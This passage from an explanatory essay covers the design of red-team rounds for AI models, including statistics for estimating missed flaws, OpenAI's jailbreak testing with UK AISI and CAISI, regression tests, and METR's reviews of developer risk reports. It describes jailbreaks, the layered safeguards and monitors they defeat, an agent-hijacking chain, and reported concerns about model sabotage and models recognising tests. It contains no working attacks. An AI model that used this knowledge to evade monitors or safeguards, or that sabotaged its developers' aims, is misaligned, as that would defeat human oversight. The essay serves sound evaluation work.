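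Variety among teams helps them find more flaws but makes the estimate of what they all missed unreliable. An organiser who wants both variety and a usable estimate could have every team spend part of its time on the same small area and base the estimate on how much their findings there overlap. The estimate would apply only to that area, and would probably still be too low because some flaws are harder to find than others.

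A sequential review usually can't produce this estimate. If Team B is told to skip everything on Team A's list, the two reports will have no flaws in common. For reports of 20 and 15 flaws, Chapman's formula would still give 335, but this number would reflect only the instructions. If Team B starts with a sealed period, the organiser can compare the flaws it found before seeing Team A's report with those in the report.

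Another option, which needs only one team, is to plant known flaws. If the team finds 8 of 10 planted flaws and 20 real ones, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 20 × 10 / 8 = 25 real flaws in total. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces this idea to the software engineer Harlan Mills. It also cites the objection that planted flaws are much easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate too low.

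### How well the estimates work in software inspection

Briand and colleagues tested capture–recapture on inspections by software professionals at NASA. The inspectors read requirements documents, including a cash machine specification with 29 known defects and a parking garage specification with 27. The researchers formed every possible group of two or more inspectors, estimated the total number of defects from the overlap in each group's findings, and compared each estimate with the known number.

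Most estimates were too low. With three inspectors, even the method that did best overall was typically off by more than 27%, and the researchers advise against using any of the methods with fewer than four. With four or more, the better methods, which allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, were typically off by 5% to 16%. Allowing for differences in skill between inspectors added little, possibly because the NASA inspectors were all experienced.

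For four or five inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife. In its simplest form, it multiplies the number of flaws that only one team found by (k − 1) / k, where k is the number of teams, and adds the result to the number of distinct flaws found. In the example with 100 flaws, four similar teams would find about 67, including about 18 that only one team found. The jackknife would estimate a total of about 80, which is still too low but much closer to the true total than the 64 from two teams.

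Porter and colleagues were less successful on a live project at Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment company. They wanted to know, straight after each inspection, what share of the defects the inspectors had caught. They tried capture–recapture but rejected it because their data did not fit its assumptions. For example, inspectors often found entirely different defects. In that situation, the estimate depends heavily on whether the reports happen to share even one defect. If two reports list 20 and 15 defects, Chapman's estimate is 335 when they have none in common and 167 when they have one.

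Red teams may well have Lucent's problem, because testers have far more to explore in a frontier model than NASA's inspectors had in the short documents they all read.

Correcting for the usual underestimate has had mixed results. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, improved their estimates by sorting the faults into groups and applying a factor based on experience, but according to Briand and colleagues, the readers in that kind of test were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tested using errors from past inspections to correct new estimates, and found theoretical limits that the data confirmed. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*,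 found that most evaluations favoured the jackknife but the field still needed experience using it in practice.

An estimate from two or three teams is therefore best treated as a rough warning. A high estimate of the remaining flaws may be a good reason to keep testing, provided the teams had the same scope and similar methods, but a low one is weak evidence that the model is nearly free of flaws.

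### Large numbers of reports

Automated attackers can produce thousands of reports, often describing the same few flaws. The Good–Turing estimate uses the flaws that appear in only one report:

P(next report reveals a new flaw) = flaws reported exactly once / total number of reports

If 2,000 confirmed reports include 40 flaws that appear only once, the estimated chance that the next confirmed report describes a new flaw is 2%. The share of flaws still undiscovered could be higher, because hundreds of rare flaws could remain if each is very unlikely to appear in any one report.

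Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to fuzzers, programs that feed software generated inputs to try to make it crash. In his example, after a fuzzer had tested a widely used image library for 12 hours with 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the program had occurred exactly once. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, or about one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes. The fuzzer had caused no crashes. The estimate also gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one, because a new kind of crash would count as a new discovery.

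Böhme also estimated how many paths the fuzzer would never have seen so far, using a formula by the statistician Anne Chao:

Estimated unseen = (seen once)² / (2 × seen twice)

After 12 hours this implied a total of about 6,400 paths, and after 24 hours about 5,200. By the end of a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low. The formula is meant to give a minimum, but it assumes the chance of each discovery stays the same, and this fuzzer used its discoveries to choose its next inputs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem adaptive bias and proposes estimates that allow for it. Red teamers also learn as they go, so the simple formulas will be unreliable for them too.

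The Good–Turing estimate needs a lot of data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a mathematical guarantee that, with N independent samples and confidence 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

With 2,000 reports and 95% confidence, the limit on the error is about 11 percentage points, so an estimate of 2% is nearly useless as a guarantee. With 200,000 reports, the limit falls to about one point. The actual error is usually much smaller than the limit. However, the guarantee applies only if the reports are independent, which rules out reports from a single attacking agent that learns from its successes.

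Nobody seems to have published a capture–recapture estimate of the flaws that several red teams all missed in a language model. Researchers have used these tools on language models for other purposes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the Good–Turing estimate to analyse why models make up facts. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses Chao's formula to estimate how many useful prompt changes a search has not yet found, and states that the estimate covers only changes that the search could eventually reach.

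The same limit applies to red teams, so an organiser who publishes an estimate should name the methods behind it. For example, the organiser should report "about 55 flaws of the kind that two teams can find by writing English prompts by hand" rather than the indefensible "about 55 flaws".

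## Running rounds in which flaws are fixed and testers try again

The US Defense Department tests the cybersecurity of new weapons and computer systems in two stages. The first is a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, in which testers work openly with the people who build and run the system and try to list every significant weakness and judge how hard each would be to exploit. The second is an adversarial assessment, in which a certified red team plays the enemy while a military unit uses the system on a realistic mission. Observers record whether the unit notices the attack, responds to it and still completes the mission.

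Between the stages, the system's developers receive the list of weaknesses and fix what they can. The red team also receives the list, along with what the cooperative testers learned about the system's design, because a real enemy could spend months gathering this information and the red team has far less time. The red team's main job is to find out how much damage a well-informed enemy could do. If its job were to search for unknown flaws, hiding the earlier findings would often make sense.

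AI developers usually repeat the cycle of testing and repair several times. Microsoft did so before releasing Bing Chat, its first product built on GPT-4. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, more than 20 experts first explored the raw model. More than 50 then tested the product with its safeguards in place, in weekly sprints. They worked with the people building the safeguards, and each week's results shaped the next steps. These testers started with a list of known risks and still found new ones, so later rounds can find new risks as well as check repairs.

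### Four months with one outside team

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) spent May to August 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and runs programs for its user.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the layers of these safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier then picks out conversations about biology, and a second AI model, the monitor, reads them and blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI also bans the accounts of users who keep asking. The monitor will usually block an attack that beats only the model's training.

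OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repeated rounds of testing in which UK AISI attacked a prototype of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. They met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on UK AISI's findings. The testers had unusually deep access, including safeguard prototypes, helpful-only models, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the monitor's written reasoning. OpenAI could also switch off individual defences for them, and it didn't ban their accounts.

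Over the four months, OpenAI worked through more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product's engineering, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policy, and some to further training of the classifiers. Several flaws were in the product's configuration, which let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, so testing the model alone would not have exposed them.

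The institute found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of testing and patching. The early rounds used an older model, OpenAI o3, with older safeguards, but OpenAI could later reproduce all seven on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. The dozen or more reports cover a longer period and probably include these seven.

The institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. This added difficulty is better evidence of improvement than a falling number of findings would be, because the testers knew more about the system each week and still had to work harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also measures progress by effort. Of two models released six months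 apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of malicious request. Even so, the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

### What the other groups found

Other outside groups also tested ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards before its release in July 2025.

| Group | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 specialists with biosafety-related PhDs | A pre-release web version with early safeguards | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's risk threshold |
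| FAR.AI, a research non-profit | ChatGPT Agent, for 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities, which beat some layers but not all |
| UK AISI | OpenAI o3 with older safeguards, then newer prototypes | Seven universal attacks |

Together, these figures don't establish that outsiders found 26 flaws. The specialists considered 69 of their 179 submissions safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the product had been too cautious about harmless biology. For each of the 16 submissions above the threshold, OpenAI either fixed the cause or decided that the content was allowed, but it doesn't say how many fell into each group.

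OpenAI also doesn't say whether the groups saw one another's findings or how many findings matched. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether FAR.AI found anything UK AISI had missed, or whether they reached any shared findings independently.

Even if OpenAI published the overlap, it would be a poor basis for estimating how many flaws remained. The groups tested different versions, and OpenAI was making repairs along the way. Once OpenAI has fixed a flaw that one group reported, a group that starts later can't find it, which makes the overlap smaller and the estimated total too high. A usable estimate has to come from teams that tested the same unrepaired version.

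OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 19 testers with PhDs in biology spent ten days looking for jailbreaks. They discussed their work and built on one another's discoveries in a Slack channel, so they count as one team when measuring overlap. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks in about 380 hours. Only three contained specific, actionable information that OpenAI considered useful for making weapons, and the monitor would have blocked those three.

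OpenAI calculates that each report took about 8.2 hours. That is a fair measure of the group's output, but it is little help in estimating how long a lone attacker would need, because the first person to find a trick may spend days on it and a colleague who reads about it on Slack may produce a second version in minutes.

In another GPT-5 exercise, people on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. The reports covered only six distinct types of jailbreak.

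Developers could make such results much easier to interpret without revealing any attack. For each confirmed flaw, they could publish which groups found it, when, on which version, and whether each group already knew about it.

### Two flaws that looked harmless

The US government's testing center, CAISI, tested the security of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Early access to the product helped its testers understand how the parts fitted together before they attacked the released version. They found two conventional security flaws, but at first thought the product's other defences made both useless to an attacker.

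After further analysis, the testers combined the two flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Nobody tried the same task under a different design, so we can't tell from this case whether staying with one product was necessary. But a shorter exercise, or one split between more teams, could easily have missed the attack. A team with a strict deadline might have reported two minor flaws and stopped, and two blind teams that found one flaw each could not have combined them.

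An organiser can reduce this risk by keeping minor findings on the list for later rounds and asking a team that knows the system to look for combinations. Ten findings make 45 possible pairs and 20 make 190, so the team will have to choose the promising ones. Its knowledge of the system helps most in making that choice.

### When the last repair goes untested

If a cycle of testing and repair ends with a repair, the public gets a version that no outside tester has attacked. This mistake is easy to make because testers report flaws until the deadline and developers want to fix them before release.

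OpenAI's releases show how often the question remains open.

| Release | What UK AISI found | State of the repairs at release |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Seven universal attacks | All patched, with further testing by the institute still to come |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | One jailbreak that beat every layer | Patch still in progress |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | A universal jailbreak, after six hours' work | Safeguards updated, but the institute could not verify the final version |
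| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI had worked to fix the reported ones, but the institute expected to find similar ones |

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in tasks the model carried out over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute to check had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't tell whether the final safeguards worked.

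OpenAI had also hired outside red teams, and it reports that the released version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that those teams had found and OpenAI had verified. This is useful evidence, but it shows only that the safeguards stopped known attacks.

*GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It concedes that the updated safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI's monitoring of accounts adds protection. The criticism is fair, because the institute had found the most worrying flaw and was in the best position to say whether the repair had worked.

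The six-hour figure doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards had weakened since 2025, because this test covered cyberattacks and the earlier work covered biology, which has different safeguards and forbidden requests.

Before the final round, the coordinator can check for this kind of configuration problem with little effort by sending the same 20 or so prompts to the testers' version and to the version awaiting release. The prompts should include some that the safeguards ought to block and some that they ought to allow. If the two versions handle any of them differently, the coordinator can fix the problem before the testers start.

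The schedule should also leave time to retest the last planned repair. If there isn't enough time, an outsider can at least review the developer's own test of the repair, much as outside experts reviewed OpenAI's evidence about its gpt-oss models. A limited release gives testers another chance to check repairs. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and continued testing before the wider release. The final report should list every repair that nobody outside the company has retested.

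### When a patch fits only the reported example

A developer can stop a particular attack without removing the weakness behind it, for example by blocking malware requests in Welsh but not in Breton.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on Nvidia A100 chips or their equivalent, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% normally, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first, and on none when OpenAI retested it after further repairs.

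This is good evidence that OpenAI stopped that attack, but much weaker evidence that it stopped related ones. UK AISI tested the same model and found universal jailbreaks against its cyber safeguards in every round, often within hours. With these jailbreaks, the model could carry out long tasks such as looking for software vulnerabilities, apparently with no loss of skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks, but UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

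The institute could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, so ordinary attackers would probably need longer to find jailbreaks. But each new jailbreak after a repair suggests that the repair did not fix the whole underlying problem.

The organiser can check whether a fix works beyond the reported examples by holding some examples back. Suppose Team A finds 20 prompts across ten languages that each work about 60% of the time. The organiser gives the developer the ten prompts in five of the languages and keeps the rest. After the fix, someone retests all 20.

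| | Success before repair | After a narrow repair | After a broad repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts the developer saw | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts the coordinator held back | 60% | 55% | 1% |

The developer should get the remaining prompts as soon as the retest is over. Holding them back may make the first repair worse, because the developer has fewer examples to work from. If the flaw could cause serious harm in a product already in use, the developer should see all the prompts right away, and the testers can write new variants for the retest.

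A retest needs many attempts, just as reproducing a finding does. As a rule of thumb, if an attack fails n times in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate is about 3/n. The limit is therefore about 3% after 100 failures and 1% after 300. This assumes that the attempts are independent and the attacker doesn't adapt.

The retest should include harmless requests too, because a developer can stop nearly any attack by making the model refuse more. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tests models on both dangerous and harmless biology questions. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the most capable GPT-5.6 model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. On the same test, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refused more of the high-risk prompts (83%) but answered fewer of the safe ones (95%).

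### Turning old attacks into regression tests

In software engineering, a regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work or brought back an old fault. An AI developer can save each jailbreak it has fixed and rerun it on every later version. Without such tests, the developer may not notice when retraining the model or rearranging its safeguards undoes a fix.

In 2025, OpenAI reused biosafety specialists' most challenging prompts as a test set for ChatGPT Agent and then for GPT-5. It also tested ChatGPT Agent's monitor on jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

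For GPT-6 Astra, this became a large part of the testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company wanted to make sure that its safeguards still covered all jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test:

- OpenAI reran known jailbreaks. It found no material regressions, and none of the earlier cyber jailbreaks produced a qualifying result on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
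- It systematically varied established attacks. None of these variations produced a successful attack on the benchmark either.
- It searched automatically for new methods. These searches did find more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks. OpenAI added further safeguards and said it was still testing them.

A model that passes its regression tests may still be vulnerable to new attacks. An organiser needs both regression tests and a search for new attacks, and should report the results separately. The statement "The model resists all 200 known jailbreaks" covers only the attacks the developer has recorded, but readers may take it to cover jailbreaks in general.

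Comparisons with older models can mislead for a related reason. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. On a set about severe biological risks, the figures were 98% and 10%. OpenAI's attacking models had written these prompts to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that this lowered the earlier models' scores. Astra is probably much harder to jailbreak, but these gaps exaggerate the improvement.

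OpenAI got half of the prompts in each set from an attacking model that it hadn't used to produce Astra's training data. Otherwise, Astra might have scored well only by learning one attacker's usual methods. Organisers can do the same with human teams by keeping some teams' attacks out of training and using them only for tests.

A useful entry in a regression set contains the exact prompts and settings, the success rate before and after the fix, several variants and a few similar but harmless requests. The coordinator should rerun the whole set after any change to the model, its filters or its standing instructions. OpenAI's procedure for flaws found after release follows a similar order. Staff may first confirm that the jailbreak is reproducible and that the safeguards missed it, then patch the automated systems, update the tests and decide whether to retrain the model.

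### When testers find less

Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-6 Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Four such organisations had also tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI reports that before release it fixed all the problems they found. The obvious explanation for the change is that Astra is safer, and OpenAI's own tests support this. Attacker models that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training also had less success against Astra than against earlier models.

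But the drop may have other causes. The criteria for Astra required evidence that the jailbroken model could still perform relevant tasks, which excludes some weaker attacks. The testers may also have had less access. For GPT-5.6 they could read the monitor's reasoning, while for Astra OpenAI mentions only feedback on which safeguard stages had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's internal testers, who could often see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks.

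The remaining possibility is that the testers had run out of ideas. OpenAI prefers organisations it has worked with through several launches, because they already know its policies and safeguards and can improve their methods over time. This helps in the middle of a project, but the developer also gets to know the testers' methods. It has already fixed the flaws that their favourite attacks exploit and added those attacks to its regression tests.

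OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing lists no round by UK AISI, which might have provided a useful comparison. This may be because the US government had asked American developers not to show the institute unreleased models, a request it dropped only in October.

A team can find fewer flaws each round even when most of a model's flaws remain. In an invented example, a model has 100 flaws, and Team A's methods can find only 16 of them. Each round, the team finds half of those it can still find. If the developer fixes only the flaws Team A reports, the team finds 8 flaws in the first round, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, which leaves 86 in the model.

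Now suppose the developer makes much broader repairs, and each round removes half of all the remaining flaws, including half of those Team A can find. The team again finds 8, then 4, then 2, but this time only about 12 flaws are left.

| | Narrow repairs | Broad repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's findings in three rounds | 8, 4, 2 | 8, 4, 2 |
| Flaws left after the third repair | 86 | About 12 |
| Findings of an equally skilled fresh team | 8 | 1 |

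The bottom row assumes that the fresh team's methods reach a different set of 16 flaws. If the team used the same methods as Team A, it would find only about one flaw whether the repairs were narrow or broad, so narrow repairs would look broad. A fresh team therefore needs different methods as well as different people.

### Using a fresh team in the last round

A fresh blinded team has not tested earlier versions of the model or read the earlier reports. Giving it the last round addresses all three problems. The team attacks the version the developer plans to release, so outsiders test the last repair. It brings its own attacks, so it isn't limited to examples the developer has already seen. It also hasn't spent months stuck on the same safeguards.

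A low count from this team would still be ambiguous, because the team might be weak or might not have had enough time. The organiser can check by giving the team both the version awaiting release and one from before the repairs, under neutral names such as "Birch" and "Maple". Whenever an attack works on one version, the team tries it on the other.

OpenAI used part of this idea in a test of GPT-5. Twenty-five people with experience in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security tried to get help with planning violent attacks. They saw answers from GPT-5's reasoning model and OpenAI o3 side by side, without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5's answer safer in 65% of comparisons. Hiding the names kept the testers from favouring the newer model just because they expected it to be better. The test measured which model seemed safer, but not how many flaws either still had.

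With two versions to compare, the fresh team's results can separate the explanations that a falling count leaves mixed together.

| What the fresh team's attacks do | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Work on the old version but not the new one | The repairs were broad |
| Work on both and resemble attacks already on file | The patches fitted only the reported examples |
| Work on both and are unlike anything on file | The earlier testers had run out of ideas or never had these |
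| Work only on the new version | A repair created a flaw |
| Rarely work on either version | The fresh team was too weak or had too little time |

The coordinator compares the fresh team's report with earlier ones only after the team has filed it, so the team stays blind throughout. The team should have the same access as the earlier testers. It also needs working accounts, documentation and help with the test setup from the first morning, because it has no experience with the product.

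A fresh team probably can't substitute for a familiar one. CAISI's combined attack depended on a detailed understanding of ChatGPT Agent, and a team with only a week and no background in the system might have missed it. It therefore makes sense in the final round for the familiar team to retest its own findings while the fresh team searches separately. The coordinator can run the regression tests at the same time.

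If the fresh team finds a serious flaw, the developer has to repair it and the cycle begins again. The organiser should decide beforehand which findings would delay the release, because that is much harder to decide fairly two days before launch. For a less serious flaw, it may be enough for the fresh team to retest the repair with new variants and the coordinator to rerun the regression set. By then the team knows the product and its safeguards, so an organiser who expects another major version should keep a different team in reserve.

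## Reviewing a developer's evidence without repeating the tests

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, so anyone could download the models and train them further. Before the release, its researchers tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that they trained it to comply with harmful requests and to do as well as possible at biology and at breaking into computer systems.

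OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise this method instead of repeating the experiment. A methodology review like this one is the form of sequential review furthest from a blind round, because the reviewer gets almost everything from the developer, including the tests, the data and often a draft conclusion.

### How the gpt-oss review worked

The review took several weeks. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and test transcripts, and could question the paper's authors for an hour. METR (2025) reports that the draft's results came from a rehearsal on an older model, o4-mini. OpenAI then ran the experiment on gpt-oss-120b, taking the reviewers' advice into account. This was good planning because the reviewers could criticise the method while it was still easy to change, and before a reassuring result for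 gpt-oss could anchor their judgement.

OpenAI limited the advice to recommendations that concerned a catastrophic risk and suggested either an additional test or a better way to draw out the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry out each recommendation within 14 business days, using data it could obtain.

According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked urgent. METR counts 17 recommendations of its own, six of them urgent. That leaves five from the other two reviewers, too few to include the remaining six urgent ones. Perhaps METR and another reviewer made the same recommendation and only the other reviewer marked it urgent. OpenAI doesn't publish who recommended what, so outsiders can't work out the overlap.

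Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so ProtocolQA could decide whether OpenAI classified a model as dangerous. METR asked for checks on the test. OpenAI replaced a version that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. It also wrote a new test of the same skill using unpublished procedures, and gave the attack version of the model extra training on procedures with deliberate mistakes.

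Other changes made the results easier to interpret. OpenAI stated how much skill, data and computing power it assumed a poorly resourced attacker would have. It also separated the questions the model refused to answer from those it couldn't answer.

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations and gave its reasons:

- **Let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best.** OpenAI had already tried this on some tests and expected little gain from rerunning the rest.
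- **Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for dangerous ability, because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly.** OpenAI replied that the test provided a unique safety signal, and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.
- **Measure how much an open model adds by answering questions that closed models refuse.** OpenAI's tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous questions. Closed models seldom refused these, so OpenAI thought the comparison would reveal little.

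OpenAI's decision to keep ProtocolQA was the most important, because that test was its main evidence that a model like o3 fell short of experts. Its reason for keeping the test was sound, but a reader might still worry that the company had kept the one test its models failed. The new test eases that worry, because gpt-oss-120b also fell short of the expert threshold on it.

The first refusal is harder to assess because OpenAI was predicting the result of a test it hadn't fully run. A reviewer who can't run the test can only accept or dispute the prediction.

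By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven recommendations for drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of its six recommendations for additional tests. So a reviewer who notices a missing test still depends on the developer to run it. The overall adoption rate is also a poor measure of the review's quality, because the 14-day limit had already ruled out the most demanding ideas.

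### Why OpenAI didn't want the experiment repeated

OpenAI argues that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such large training experiments. An outside team with fewer resources would probably have produced a weaker attack version, which couldn't show the worst case. OpenAI therefore thought outsiders would be more useful looking for gaps in its own work. It hopes to use this approach wherever repeating the tests is impractical.

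This is a good argument against repeating the training, but the training is only part of the experiment. Once OpenAI had made the attack version, an outsider could test it without a large computing budget. SecureBio ran its own biology tests and red teaming on it, and found that it generally did better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model that nobody had retrained for the comparison, but was less reliable than o3. An organiser can copy this arrangement by having the developer do the expensive step, one outsider review the method and another test the result.

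### What METR couldn't settle

METR says it didn't judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also didn't consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, the review didn't cover the possibility that a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which someone else could then misuse.

The most serious gap concerned the threshold for "High" capability, the level of dangerous ability that the experiment was supposed to rule out. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI answered that it judges this holistically from test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. OpenAI lists this recommendation as implemented, while METR considers it only partly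 addressed.

METR could therefore help improve the measurements, but it couldn't check whether the results were low enough to justify the conclusion. Reviewers can't confirm that a model is below a threshold if the developer won't tell them what the threshold is.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its published risk reports, Anthropic uses test results and other evidence to make a case for how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. An outside review of such a report is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review, which covers the whole argument from evidence to conclusion.

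METR's series of reviews began with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where sabotage means harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the same risk for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether that model could automate scientific research, especially AI research, and so lead to a catastrophe.

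| | Sabotage, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | 6 March to 27 April 2026 |
| Main material | Unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review, sample test data, answers to questions | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, some results of internal monitoring |
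| Anthropic's conclusion | METR agreed | METR agreed | METR agreed |
| Anthropic's evidence | Mostly adequate | Several supporting claims weak | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |

The main disagreement about sabotage was over how much Anthropic's behaviour tests could show, since a model may recognise that it is being tested. METR also thought the evidence on the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities was thin.

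METR's agreement with Anthropic rested partly on evidence from outside Anthropic's reports. METR says it would have been less confident about sabotage if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. On automated research, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but it also considered its own test results and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. A reviewer working before release would have no record of public use to consider.

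### What changed after METR's questions

Early in the 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on. METR wanted to use the model's written reasoning as evidence, so one assumption was that training hadn't directly rewarded or penalised what the model wrote there. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. Without running any tests, METR asked for details, and Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

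METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, a sensible use of blinding. It had completed only one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

An earlier draft of that review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version lists 3 and 9. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues after Anthropic revised the text. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic hadn't clearly stated, in testable terms, which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

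The number of issues can fall without the evidence improving. On automated research, METR dropped two issues because it expected Anthropic to correct its description of a staff survey, though the survey itself would stay the same. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and recommends the review of the original, which shows what the reviewers thought before Anthropic responded.

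### How reviewers took apart a survey

A reader can find a lot in the survey without running the model. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could, and this was its main evidence that the model couldn't automate AI research.

METR found several problems with the survey. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely", defined as below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have given the same reassuring result. Employees were told in the opening text that Anthropic would use their answers to help rule the dangerous level of ability in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Five employees originally gave more worrying answers,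 and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR had already discussed this survey in its sabotage review in March, where it repeated the claim that all five had changed their answers. During the next review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Even a careful reviewer can repeat a developer's mistake when the developer's account is the only source. Asking for the individual answers would have been an easy safeguard.

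METR also objected to the inference from the survey. Even if a model can't fully replace researchers, it could speed up their work enough to be dangerous, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Anthropic's argument also assumed, without showing it, that AI research would be automated earlier than other risky fields.

### What a review of documents tends to miss

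These cases suggest that reviewers can be very good at finding faulty inferences, missing tests and overstated conclusions. They are less likely to find mistakes in how the developer ran its tests. Anthropic told METR privately that one set of experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6's true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability being tested, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered errors.

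Documents also describe how a system should work, which may not be how it works in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons hadn't run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. METR hadn't reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, so it wasn't at fault for missing this. But a reviewer who had read those sections could still have missed it unless they asked for a list of every place the filters were supposed to run and checked some of them.

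Greater access may help with both problems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report, and they call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. By then, Anthropic had begun giving another METR team access similar to an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026).

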